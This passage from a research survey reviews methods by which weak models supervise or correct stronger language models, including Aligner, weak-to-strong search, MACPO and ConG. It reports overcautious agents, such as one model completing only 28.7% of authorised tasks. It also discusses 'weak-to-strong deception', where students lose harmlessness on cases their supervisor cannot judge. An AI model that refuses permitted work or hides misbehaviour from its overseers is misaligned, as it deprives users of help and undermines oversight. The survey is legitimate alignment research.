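The evidence for correcting as the model writes is stronger in mathematics. With Llama3-70B-Instruct as the upstream model, a 2B corrector working sentence by sentence improved accuracy about as much as a 70B corrector working on whole answers. A 2B model can't hold as much mathematical knowledge as a 70B one, so the upstream model presumably did most of the reasoning after each correction.

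Stream Aligner is also faster than Aligner. It took 20% less time per token, and its delay before the first token was a tenth as long. But its corrector still has to write out the sentences it leaves unchanged.

### A small model can write just the opening

If openings matter so much, the small model could write only the opening. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun is Half Done*, first tested the premise by comparing the first 100 tokens of good answers to more than 700 prompts with nine openings that a large base model wrote itself. The base model gave the good openings only middling likelihood, even though they led to better answers. As it read further into a good answer, it predicted the next words more easily, and its predictions improved most at the very beginning. So the large model often failed to start a good answer, even though it could continue one.

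Their small model, Pilot-3B, drafts an answer, and the large model checks how likely it finds each token. Once the average probability over six tokens reaches 0.8, the large model takes over. Song and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF prompts, using a reward model to compare each answer with a reference answer. The win rates give helpfulness first and harmlessness second:

| Large model | Alone | Corrected by Aligner | Opening by Pilot-3B |
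|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 73.0% / 47.0% | 89.6% / 87.8% | 94.9% / 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.9% / 47.7% | 88.4% / 87.8% | 95.7% / 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 55.3% / 38.4% | 79.6% / 82.5% | 95.6% / 98.0% |

The large models were raw base models with no chat training, so they had a lot of room to improve. It is unclear how much of these answers the large models wrote. Pilot-3B could draft up to 512 tokens, the maximum answer length in this test, and the results don't include Pilot-3B working alone. In a sample from AlpacaEval 2, where answers could be longer, 57 of 100 switches happened when the draft was already partway into a detailed answer. Much of the improvement may come from Pilot-3B, which was itself trained partly on answers by 27B and 70B chat models.

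The method added almost no time. It took 0.84 to 1.03 times the large model's usual time per token, while Aligner took 1.06 to 1.35 times.

### Weak-to-strong search

A small model can also steer a large one without writing anything. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, had the large model write several continuations and used two small models to choose among them. One of the small models has been through preference training, and the other is the same model before that training. The score of a partial answer *y′* is

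$$\text{score}(y') = \log \pi_{\text{tuned}}(y'\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{untuned}}(y'\mid x)$$

This is the DPO implicit reward without the factor β, applied to an unfinished answer. Suppose the large model offers three ways to continue its answer about the neighbour, and the small models give these log-probabilities:

| Continuation | Tuned | Untuned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn your own music up until they notice" | −18.0 | −16.5 | −1.5 |
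| "Try to ignore it for a few weeks" | −20.5 | −20.1 | −0.4 |
| "Knock on their door and explain the problem" | −24.0 | −27.2 | +3.2 |

The search keeps the third continuation, although both small models assign it the lowest probability of the three. The large model then writes several continuations of the chosen text, and the process repeats. In practice the search keeps more than one partial answer at a time. With the 70B models, it kept two, sampled two 30-token continuations of each, and kept the best two of the four.

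It isn't obvious that a score designed for complete answers should work on half an answer. The justification is that, for an ideally tuned model, each new token's contribution equals the change in the answer's expected value *V*. These changes add up to

$$\beta\,\text{score}(y') = V(x,y') - V(x)$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so the highest score goes to the start that is expected to lead to the best answer. But *V* applies when the tuned small model finishes the answer. Here the large model finishes it, so the score is only an estimate.

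Zhou and colleagues tested the method on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. The figures are length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. The guide was Zephyr-7B, which scored 13.2% alone, and the "best of several" column uses the same scoring rule once, on finished answers:

| Large model | Ordinary answer | Best of several | Weak-to-strong search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% |
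| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 16.2% | 17.6% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0% | 19.6% | 20.1% |

A second guide, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, scored 9.5% alone but raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 39.1%. Two separate reward models also scored the answers found by search higher than the ordinary ones in every case. These results are some of the clearest evidence that a weak model can improve a much stronger chat model, because the strong model writes every word and has already had chat training.

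However, much of the gain with Zephyr came from choosing among finished answers, which accounts for 3.6 of the 4.1 points for GPT-3.5. Intervening earlier helped more with Tulu, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct gained 1.5 points from choosing among finished answers and 4.7 from the search. The benchmark has no separate score for harmlessness. The method also needs a lot of computation, since the large model writes four continuations at a time in the 70B setting and 16 with the smaller models.

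### Intervening word by word

Some methods let the small model intervene at any word. In *Nudging* (2024), the large base model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a set threshold. A small aligned model then supplies the next word, and the large model resumes. The results depend heavily on the models. *To Intervene or Not* (2026) compared several pairs and found that guidance sometimes made the large model worse. According to *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026), this can happen when a general-purpose guide model overrides the habits a specialised model learned for its field.

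A supervisor that checks every word will often be uncertain whether to accept it. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a supervisor with 4 million parameters that accepts or rejects each token a larger model proposes. On most tokens, it was close to maximum uncertainty. The paper's method, TUSA, multiplies the supervisor's confidence by a measure of how rare the proposed token is, so that words like "the" hardly count. The supervisor intervenes only when this product is high compared with recent tokens. This skipped about half of the interventions.

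They tested TUSA on Llama and Mistral models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The abstract says it improves "safety preference" by up to 15.6% over supervising every token. That figure is an overall preference score on a safety dataset, for Mistral-7B-v0.1, and it combines a 36.2% gain in helpfulness with a 5.5% *loss* in harmlessness. Averaged over the five models, the changes relative to constant supervision were:

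| Dataset | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | +12.4% | +1.0% |
| BeaverTails | +14.1% | −5.9% |
| HarmfulQA | +8.4% | −1.3% |

Intervening less often mostly improved helpfulness. Harmlessness fell mainly in the Mistral models, which suggests that some of the supervisor's low-confidence rejections had been preventing harm.

### MetaAligner and several objectives at once

MetaAligner, by Yang and colleagues, rewrites finished answers as Aligner does, but its prompt lists the qualities to improve. Its term "weak-to-strong correction" means turning a weak answer into a stronger one, regardless of which model is larger. In some of the experiments, a small model does correct the answers of a much larger one.

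The training data comes from preference pairs labeled separately for each quality. If answer A is less harmful and answer B is more helpful, the pair gives two training examples. The corrector learns to turn B into A when prompted for harmlessness, and A into B when prompted for helpfulness. Pairs that tie on some quality also train it to rewrite an answer without making it worse.

GPT-4 compared answers with the reference answers in HH-RLHF before and after correction. The gains in win rate, in percentage points, give helpfulness first and harmlessness second:

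| Upstream model | 1.1B corrector | 7B corrector | 13B corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +7.4 / +6.6 | +14.4 / +16.6 | +19.4 / +16.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +7.5 / +1.4 | +21.5 / +15.9 | +25.0 / +18.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +1.6 / −3.8 | +19.1 / +19.2 | +20.6 / +21.2 |

The smallest corrector helped Llama2-70B-Chat, a model 63 times its size, but made Claude 3 Sonnet's answers more harmful. Within most model families, the gains shrank as the upstream model grew. Larger correctors offset this. That is discouraging for weak supervision, where the supervisor can't just be made larger.

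These gains conflict with the 2025 test, in which correctors trained on HH-RLHF pairs made the answers of newer Llama and Qwen models worse. One possible reason is that Yang and colleagues used reward models to judge the HH-RLHF pairs, which would have removed some of the noise in the crowdworkers' labels. The upstream models and the sizes of the correctors also differed.

A user can add a new quality by describing it in the prompt. Asking the 7B corrector for more specific answers raised Llama2-70B-Chat's win rate on that quality by 25 points, with no further training. But the qualities interfere with one another. Asking for fairness, for example, made answers less readable and less factual.

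### What the strong model has to allow

These methods need different kinds of access to the strong model, which determines whether a developer can use them on a commercial model.

| Method | What it needs from the strong model |
|---|---|
| Aligner, MetaAligner | The finished answer |
| Stream Aligner | One sentence at a time, and the ability to continue from altered text |
| Weak-to-strong search | Several continuations of the same partial answer |
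| Opening by Pilot-3B | The probability of each drafted token, and the ability to continue the draft |
| Nudging | The probability of its most likely next token, and the ability to continue after an inserted word |
| TUSA | Its ranked candidates for every token, and control over which one it uses |

Stream Aligner and weak-to-strong search work with text alone, but both need the strong model to continue a partial answer, which isn't possible through a service that accepts only complete messages. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct could continue partial answers, but it had to process the whole text again after every interruption, so Zhou and colleagues used chunks of 100 tokens instead of 30.

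A developer who controls the model's weights can avoid that repeated reading. In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) built correctors as small add-ons to the upstream model, with one for each of six types of harm and another to choose between them. The add-ons reuse the computation the model has already done on the conversation, so correction takes less computation. However, this is no longer weak supervision, because the corrector has the upstream model's own abilities.

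### Correcting an agent before it acts

Intervening early matters more for models that carry out tasks with tools, because correcting the final message can't undo a deleted file. Thought-Aligner (2026) applies the idea of correcting a response's opening to these agents. A small editor model rewrites the agent's reasoning before each action, and the unchanged agent then chooses its action using the new reasoning.

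Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, trained a similar module and tested it on recent systems. Their benchmark contains authorised tasks that look risky and routine-looking tasks that involve something forbidden. Many current models handle the first kind badly. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the forbidden actions but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks. Rewriting the reasoning raised completion of the authorised tasks in all ten combinations of model and agent software, by an average of 18.2 percentage points. It also improved the blocking of forbidden actions by an average of 5.4 points, although blocking got worse in two of the combinations.

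The result suggests that a lightweight corrector can still help models far newer than Llama 2, and can reduce excessive caution without a general loss of safety. But it is based on completed tasks and blocked actions, so it doesn't show whether such a corrector would make a current chat model's answers more helpful or less harmful.

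## Training on answers that weak models write

A weak model has to write the whole training answer from its own knowledge when it has no draft from a stronger model to correct. Plain fine-tuning on such answers has left chat models slightly worse than the weak models that wrote the answers. Two more complex methods did much better, but in one the supervisor also learns from the student, and the other wasn't tested for harmlessness.

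### A 70B student and its 7B teachers

In *MACPO*, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2024) used plain fine-tuning as a baseline for their own method. They took 10,000 training examples each from HH-RLHF's helpfulness part, its harmlessness part, and PKU-SafeRLHF, and split each set in half. They fine-tuned three weak teacher models (Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, all without earlier chat training) to reproduce the preferred answers in the first half. The teachers then answered the prompts in the second half, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama2-70B on those answers.

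A separate reward model scored the student's answers from 0 to 100. The student got 38.3 on the helpfulness prompts, 58.5 on the harmlessness prompts and 51.4 on PKU-SafeRLHF, an average of 49.41. Because the same reward model scored all three sets, the harmlessness figure measures the general quality of answers to provocative prompts rather than harm separately.

Lyu and colleagues did not report a strong ceiling, which here would be the score of a 70B model fine-tuned on the preferred answers themselves, so PGR cannot be calculated. They scored the teachers on 100 of the helpfulness questions. The teachers averaged between 42.3 and 42.9, while the student, apparently at this stage of its training, averaged 38.0 despite having about nine times as many parameters. When asked for the cruellest thing one could say to someone, the student answered with an insult.

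In classification, by contrast, students usually outperform their supervisors. One likely reason for the difference is that a small model's writing is easy to imitate. In side experiments with artificial errors, Burns and colleagues found that students generalized better when their supervisor's mistakes were hard to copy. Wrong labels may have no pattern that a large model can easily learn, whereas a small model's answers are consistently vague and short.

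The weak model was more useful as a judge than as a writer. In another baseline, the 70B model wrote two answers to each prompt, the Llama2-7B teacher scored them, and the 70B model trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. The 70B model then averaged 53.61, about four points more than with plain fine-tuning, although it scored two points lower on the harmlessness prompts. The two baselines also use different training methods, so the switch from writing to judging may not explain the whole difference.

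### The auxiliary confidence loss

Burns and colleagues had proposed a way to stop students from copying their supervisors' mistakes, the auxiliary confidence loss. It rewards the student for trusting its own view, even where that contradicts the weak label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat{f}_t(x)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The student's prediction is *f*, the weak label is *f_w*, and *f̂_t* is the student's prediction rounded to yes or no. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student first learns from the weak labels what the task is.

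Suppose the supervisor assigns "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student assigns it 0.2, which rounds to 0. With α at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the two terms combine into a target of 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175. Training then moves the student from 0.2 toward 0.175, slightly further from its supervisor. Without the extra term, the target would have been 0.7.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss recovered nearly 80% of the gap on language classification instead of about 25%. With smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found only a slight improvement from the same loss. Swapping the two predictions in the supervisor's term gave more consistent gains. The swap makes the student concentrate on the supervisor's most likely answer instead of matching its uncertainty.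 *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues that methods for improving weak supervision should also consider whether the strong model can answer correctly itself.

The loss doesn't transfer easily to written answers. Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that half the examples in each batch came out as "yes". They say this balancing is practical only with a small number of classes, and a chat model chooses each token from tens of thousands of possibilities.

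Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the student on a mix of the teachers' answers and its own, as a substitute for the confidence loss. This did not help: the average was 49.07, compared with 49.41 without the student's answers. But the result is little evidence about the confidence loss itself. A model learns nothing, on average, from text it has just sampled from itself, because it already produces such text with the right frequency. The added answers therefore mostly keep the student's behavior as it was, whereas the confidence loss makes the student more certain of its own predictions.

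### Copying the style without the mistakes

In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) told small models to answer questions in the style of a pirate, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini on the answers. They designed the task to separate the style, which the students should learn, from the weak models' errors, which the students should ignore. Falcon-7B, for example, answered in pirate style that John Wayne had played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, but Paul Newman played the role.

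Plain fine-tuning passed on both the style of the weak answers and their poor content. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", one GPT-3.5 student produced a line of pirate talk and no rhymes, though the original model answered the question easily. The worse the weak answers were, the worse the student's content became.

Holding the student close to its original self doesn't solve the problem. In a simplified linear model of the task, Somerstep and colleagues proved a lower bound on the student's error. Leaving out a further term that is never negative, it is

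$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{1}{1+\eta}\right)^2 \varepsilon_{\text{weak}}^2 + \left(\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\right)^2 \varepsilon_{\text{orig}}^2$$

Here ε_weak is the weak model's distance from the ideal answer, ε_orig is the untrained strong model's distance from it, and η is the strength of the pull towards the original model. The bound never reaches zero. If both distances are 1, it is 1 with no pull and falls to 0.5 when η is 1, but a stronger pull raises it again because the student stops learning the accent.

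Their alternative is to have the strong model write new training answers. They show it a few of the weak model's answers as examples, and it answers the remaining questions in the same style. The developer then fine-tunes the strong model on those new answers. Given the weak model's examples, GPT-3.5 kept the accent and named Paul Newman.

The table compares this with two other approaches for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o scored content and style from 1 to 10, and the figures are averages over four weak models:

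| Training answers | TruthfulQA, content / style | AlpacaEval, content / style |
|---|---|---|
| From a GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on weak answers | 3.8 / 7.3 | 5.2 / 7.0 |
| Weak answers mixed with the strong model's own | 6.9 / 3.8 | 8.1 / 2.8 |
| Strong model's answers in the weak model's style | 7.3 / 7.3 | 8.2 / 5.7 |

The mixture in the middle row is close to what Lyu and colleagues used in place of the confidence loss. The mixture protected the content, but the student learned little of the accent, as the bound would predict.

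Somerstep and colleagues also argue that beating the weak supervisor is too low a standard. A developer who already has a strong model wants to know whether weak training improves it, and in their experiments, students trained directly on weak answers often got worse. However, the pirate task includes nothing like harmlessness, for which it is harder to separate what the supervisor is meant to teach from its mistakes.

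### How MACPO works

MACPO, short for multi-agent contrastive preference optimization, starts from the plainly trained student and the three teachers. It also needs a bad copy of every model. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned fresh copies of the teachers on examples of bad behaviour from the first half of the data, then fine-tuned a copy of the 70B model on the answers of a bad teacher. The bad copies stay fixed from then on. Each round has four steps:

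1. The three teachers answer every held-out prompt, and the system keeps the answer that the student finds least surprising.
2. The bad copy of the student answers the same prompt.
3. The student trains on the pair with DPO, with the teacher's answer marked as better.
4. The updated student answers the prompts, and each teacher trains to prefer the student's answer to one by the teacher's own bad copy.

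The next round begins with the updated teachers. Lyu and colleagues also add a little SFT on the preferred answer, because DPO alone can make good answers less likely along with the bad ones.

Each model thus gets its good examples from another model and its bad examples from a version of itself. The good examples come from another model because models that train repeatedly on their own good answers tend to deteriorate. For bad examples, a model's own answers work better because they contain the faults it is most likely to repeat, and penalizing an answer it would never have written teaches it little.

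The measure of surprise in step 1 is perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\log P_S(y_m \mid y_{<m}, x)\right)$$

Here *P_S* is the probability the student gives each token of the answer, and *n* is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 12 means the student was about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

Lyu and colleagues treat high perplexity as a sign of errors, but their evidence is thin. On the 100 sampled questions, the teachers' average perplexity ranged from 11.87 (Llama3) to 12.00 (Llama2). Teachers with lower perplexity earned higher rewards, but the differences are tiny. The student's own answers don't fit this pattern, since they had the lowest perplexity (9.80) and also the lowest reward.

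### Three rounds of training

The reward model's scores rose in every round:

| Training of Llama2-70B | HH-RLHF, helpfulness | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | PKU-SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT on weak answers | 38.30 | 58.49 | 51.44 | 49.41 |
| SFT with the student's answers mixed in | 37.09 | 59.29 | 50.83 | 49.07 |
| MACPO, round 1 | 58.06 | 59.20 | 61.16 | 59.47 |
| MACPO, round 2 | 69.08 | 69.55 | 63.43 | 67.35 |
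| MACPO, round 3 | 69.81 | 70.25 | 63.49 | 67.85 |

Most of the gain came in the first two rounds. When asked again for the cruellest thing to say, the student's answer now explained how such language hurts people and contained no insult.

Human evaluators compared MACPO's answers with those of three other methods on 100 prompts from each test set. In "self-rewarding", the 70B student scores its own answers and trains on the resulting pairs. In RLCD, the untrained 70B model writes one answer under instructions to behave well and another under instructions to behave badly. Each cell gives MACPO's wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties:

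| MACPO against | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with the student's answers mixed in | 91 – 3 | 69 – 14 | 90 – 1 |
| Self-rewarding | 80 – 11 | 66 – 19 | 56 – 16 |
| RLCD | 74 – 12 | 50 – 23 | 80 – 5 |

These are large margins, and chance can't explain them. On HH-RLHF, they are consistently smaller for harmlessness than for helpfulness.

MACPO's advantage was much smaller on MT-Bench, the set of general questions on which Ji and colleagues had tested Aligner. GPT-4 gave MACPO's student 4.63 out of 10, compared with 4.59 for RLCD and 2.11 for plain SFT. RLCD uses no weak teacher, so the 70B model scored almost as high by learning from its own answers.

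The method did worse when any of three parts was changed. When the student trained on its own good answers instead of the teachers', its scores fell from the second round on. When the bad answers came from the bad teachers instead of the student's own bad copy, performance dropped substantially. Choosing a teacher's answer at random instead of by perplexity lowered the final average from 67.85 to 64.50. About three-quarters of that loss came from the harmlessness prompts, where the score fell from 70.25 to 62.49. The perplexity filter therefore seems useful, even though the reason given for it is weak.

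With only one teacher, the student got worse after the second round on all three datasets. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the good answers. But a student with one teacher also has nothing to choose from, so the experiment removes the filter as well as the variety. Choosing at random among three teachers led to a much smaller decline, from 64.63 in round two to 64.50 in round three, which suggests that variety helps even without the filter.

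### When the supervisor learns from the student

The teachers improved in every round by training on the 70B student's answers, so by the third round they were stronger than the original 7B models. They ended up scoring higher than the 70B students trained by competing methods. MACPO therefore doesn't show that those original models could have supervised the student to a score of 67.85.

Round one is the best measure of that, because the student trained before the teachers had learned anything from it. The student's average score rose by 10.1 points over plain SFT, a little more than half of the final gain. On the harmlessness prompts, round one added only 0.7 points, and the other 11 came after the teachers had changed. Further training alone might account for some of those 11 points. Lyu and colleagues checked this by freezing the teachers throughout, which lowered the scores for both helpfulness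 and harmlessness.

A supervisor that improves during training can still be analogous to a human overseer, since people also learn from reading a capable model's answers. Burns and colleagues use the term "scalable oversight" for methods in which the supervisor interacts with the strong model to supervise it better, and they regard these methods as a complement to weak-to-strong generalization. MACPO combines scalable oversight with weak-to-strong generalization.

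MACPO's teachers, however, never evaluate the student's answers before learning from them. The procedure labels every answer by the student as good and every answer by a teacher's bad copy as bad. A human overseer doing the same would accept whatever the AI writes as the standard of good behaviour, then train the AI further by that standard. If the student had a subtle flaw, the teachers could learn it and reinforce it in the student in the next round. The procedure uses no new human judgments after the start, so it has no way to detect the flaw.

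The bad copies also pose a problem for the analogy. Training a 70B model from 2023 to misbehave is fairly safe in a laboratory, but doing the same to a system that people can't oversee could create the kind of danger that safety measures are meant to prevent.

### Writing by contrast

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) keeps the weak supervisor fixed and tries to get better answers out of it. The method, ConG, compares two versions of the same small model, one from before DPO and one from after. At each step, it picks the token with the highest value of

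$$g(y_t) = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_t) - (1-\alpha)\log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_t)$$

Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the answer so far. When α is 1, the second term vanishes and the trained model writes as usual. When α is 0, only the difference between the two versions counts. That difference is one token's contribution to the DPO implicit reward, which Tao and Li used to judge finished answers. This α is unrelated to the α in the confidence loss.

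Suppose the small model is advising on the noisy neighbour and has written "First,". With α at 0.5, three invented candidates for the next word would score as follows:

| Next word | Probability after DPO | Probability before DPO | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "complain" | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.57 |
| "talk" | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| "serenade" | 0.002 | 0.000001 | +0.69 |

Ordinary decoding would choose "complain", the most likely word. The contrast favours "talk", because DPO made it much more likely. It would favour "serenade" even more, but the method first discards any word less than a tenth as likely as the top word. This removes "serenade", so the method chooses "talk".

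The strong model first learns to reproduce the resulting answers through SFT. It then writes its own answer to each prompt and goes through DPO, with the small model's answer always marked as better. The paper justifies this with a proof that the strong model's imitations can't, on average, receive a higher implicit reward than the answers they imitate. But that reward is the small model's own measure of quality, so this stage would penalize the strong model's answer even if it were better than the small model's.

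### 3B models supervising 7B and 8B models

In the main experiments, Qwen2.5-3B supervised Qwen2.5-7B, and Llama3.2-3B supervised Llama3-8B. All four had already been through chat training. The scores below are averages of four win rates, two from AlpacaEval 2 and two from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts drawn from real users' conversations. GPT-4 was the judge:

| Training of the strong model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B |
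|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| SFT on answers by the 3B model before DPO | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| SFT with the auxiliary confidence loss | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| SFT on ordinary answers by the 3B model after DPO | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Tao and Li's weak preference labels | 43.5 | 32.6 |
| SFT on contrastive answers | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| SFT on contrastive answers, then DPO | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Plain training on the small models' ordinary answers added only 0.7 points, even after DPO had improved those models. These students did slightly worse than their supervisors, as in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues. The Qwen supervisor averaged 37.8, and the Llama supervisor averaged 31.3 across its four win rates. Students trained on contrastive answers clearly beat their supervisors.

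Both students were about ten points worse after training with the confidence loss than before training. This training probably used the answers from before DPO, since the scores are close to those from training on these answers without the loss. If so, the loss helped by about two points.

The methods ranked in the same order whether judged by GPT-4, GPT-5 or a small set of human ratings. Longer answers account for some of the improvement. Qwen2.5-7B's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 21.7 points, but its length-adjusted rate rose by only 10.7. The gap was smaller for Llama3-8B, whose raw and length-adjusted rates rose by 13.1 and 10.2 points.

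The full method also did little damage to the students' other abilities. Their scores on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within a point of their starting values. But plain training on weak answers lowered both students' scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by four to five points.

The supervision was only partly weak, because some of it came from a reward model about as large as the students. To prepare each 3B model, the researchers had it write five answers to every training prompt. The 8-billion-parameter reward model picked the best and worst answers for DPO. Contrastive decoding exaggerates whatever DPO changed in the small model, so it also exaggerates the reward model's preferences.

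The gap between supervisor and student was also narrow. A 7B student improved less with a 1.5B supervisor than with a 3B one, and most with another 7B model. That is discouraging for supervising far more capable systems this way. The two models don't need to come from the same family, though. Llama3-8B reached 42.8 with Qwen2.5-3B as its supervisor, slightly more than with the smaller Llama.

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how well a model follows instructions, which is a form of helpfulness. Neither measures harmlessness, so it is unknown whether ConG makes a strong model safer. It might, if DPO had taught the small model to handle dangerous requests well. But contrastive decoding would also exaggerate a tendency to refuse, and a student trained on the resulting answers could refuse harmless requests too.

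## When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

Developers usually train a chat model for helpfulness and harmlessness together, and improving one can worsen the other. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked where a strong student becomes less harmless when a weak model supervises it and another goal competes with harmlessness. The supervisor can notice losses on cases it understands, but if the student gets worse only on cases the supervisor doesn't understand, it may look safe when it isn't. Yang and colleagues call these hidden losses "weak-to-strong deception" and report finding them in almost every experiment. Many of the losses are on cases where the supervisor is unsure, but this doesn't mean the student is hiding anything, and a simpler explanation fits most of the results.

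### Four regions of knowledge

Each test pair contains a safer and a more harmful answer to the same prompt. A model's confidence *M* is the Bradley–Terry probability it assigns to the safer answer being better.

A model gets the pair right if *M* is at least 0.5, and it "knows" the pair if *M* is at least 0.75. A model with an *M* of 0.7 is therefore right but doesn't count as knowing the pair. A model that is confidently wrong doesn't count as knowing it either.

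Yang and colleagues trained a copy of the weak model and a copy of the strong model on the dataset's own labels to measure each model's knowledge. The weak copy also supervises the student, which is separate from the strong copy and learns harmlessness only from the weak copy's labels.

The two models' knowledge divides the test pairs into four regions. Yang and colleagues argue that harmlessness should be lost in this order:

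| Order | Region | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither model knows | Both models are unsure anyway |
| 2 | Only the weak model knows | The student is unsure, and the supervisor can notice |
| 3 | Both models know | The supervisor can notice |
| 4 | Only the strong model knows | The supervisor can't notice, and the strong model's extra ability should be useful here |

The deception score measures how much of the loss falls in the last region. It compares a student trained only for harmlessness with one that also had a competing goal. A "flip" is a pair that the harmlessness-only student gets right and the other student gets wrong:

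$$\text{DS} = \frac{\text{flips on pairs that only the strong model knows}}{\text{all flips}}$$

Here is an example with invented counts for 4,000 test pairs:

| Region | Pairs | Right without the competing goal | Flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model knows | 1,600 | 840 | 150 | 18% |
| Only the weak model knows | 200 | 180 | 10 | 6% |
| Both models know | 800 | 780 | 40 | 5% |
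| Only the strong model knows | 1,400 | 1,200 | 200 | 17% |
| Total | 4,000 | 3,000 | 400 | 13% |

The deception score is 200/400, or 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if there were only four flips and two fell in the last region, so the score doesn't measure how much harmlessness the student lost. It also doesn't count pairs that the competing goal changed from wrong to right.

### Three training conditions

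The harmlessness data came from CAI-Harmless, a single-turn dataset related to HH-RLHF. Yang and colleagues used 4,000 pairs to train the weak and strong copies, 4,000 for the weak model to label, and 4,000 for testing. They trained each student under three conditions:

- **No conflict.** The student learns only from the weak harmlessness labels.
- **Explicit conflict.** Whenever the student prefers the more harmful answer in a training pair, an extra term rewards it for doing so. The term has half the weight of the main loss.
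- **Implicit conflict.** The student also trains on 4,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF with their original labels.

Implicit conflict is the closest to ordinary chat training. Explicit conflict is more like having a second supervisor who wants harmful answers.

The first experiments trained reward models, using the four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and OPT models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. Later experiments trained language models directly on preference pairs and added Mistral-7B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, and Llama 3.1 8B.

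Most of the preference training used SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen starting copy. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, so the confidence becomes

$$M(x) = \sigma\left(\frac{\log \pi(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x)}{|y_{\text{safe}}|} - \frac{\log \pi(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x)}{|y_{\text{harm}}|}\right)$$

where |*y*| is the number of tokens in the answer. A confidence of 0.75 requires the safer answer's tokens to be three times as likely, on a geometric average, as the harmful one's. That is a demanding standard. With the settings in these experiments, a model that has just reached SimPO's target margin has a confidence of only 0.62, so it counts as not knowing the pair.

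The students could write text after this training, but Yang and colleagues measured only the probabilities the students assigned to the two existing answers. A flip therefore shows that a student's preference between two given texts changed, not that the student would write a harmful answer itself.

### Scores rose with the gap in ability

Among the reward models, students were usually more accurate on harmlessness than their supervisors, sometimes even with a competing goal. The deception scores were all around or above 0.2, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. They rose with stronger students and fell with stronger supervisors.

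Preference training with SimPO or DPO produced the same pattern, and so did the Llama models. Yang and colleagues compared Llama 3 with the newer Llama 3.1 and concluded that ability matters more than size. The pattern also held when they changed the confidence threshold to 0.70, 0.80 or 0.85, although all of these are strict. In the explicit condition, halving the weight of the harmful reward lowered the scores.

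Another small test, on honesty, used 400 pairs in each part of the data. The weak model taught GPT-2 students to prefer admitting ignorance on unanswerable questions, while 2,000 other pairs trained them toward the competing goal of helpfulness. Some of the flips again occurred on pairs that only the strong model could judge correctly.

These results are less reliable for two reasons. First, Yang and colleagues ran each experiment once and don't report how many pairs would flip between two students trained the same way with different random seeds. Such flips would also produce a positive deception score. Second, under SimPO, students supervised by the two smallest GPT-2 models were less accurate than their supervisors even without a competing goal, and larger supervisors did not reliably solve this. Some students were therefore poor judges of harmlessness to begin with.

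The DPO scores also tend to be lower for longer answers, because Yang and colleagues calculated confidence from the total log-probability of each answer divided by 50, without subtracting the starting model's log-probability as the DPO implicit reward does. They acknowledge this bias.

### The stolen electricity example

The paper illustrates a flip with a user who asks how to steal electricity. The harmful answer lists five methods, and the safer one suggests assistance programmes and other legal options. GPT-2 supervised Mistral-7B with SimPO, and the models gave the safer answer these confidences:

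| Model | Confidence in the safer answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained on the dataset's labels | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on the dataset's labels | 0.99 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on GPT-2's labels | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on GPT-2's labels and helpfulness data | 0.30 |

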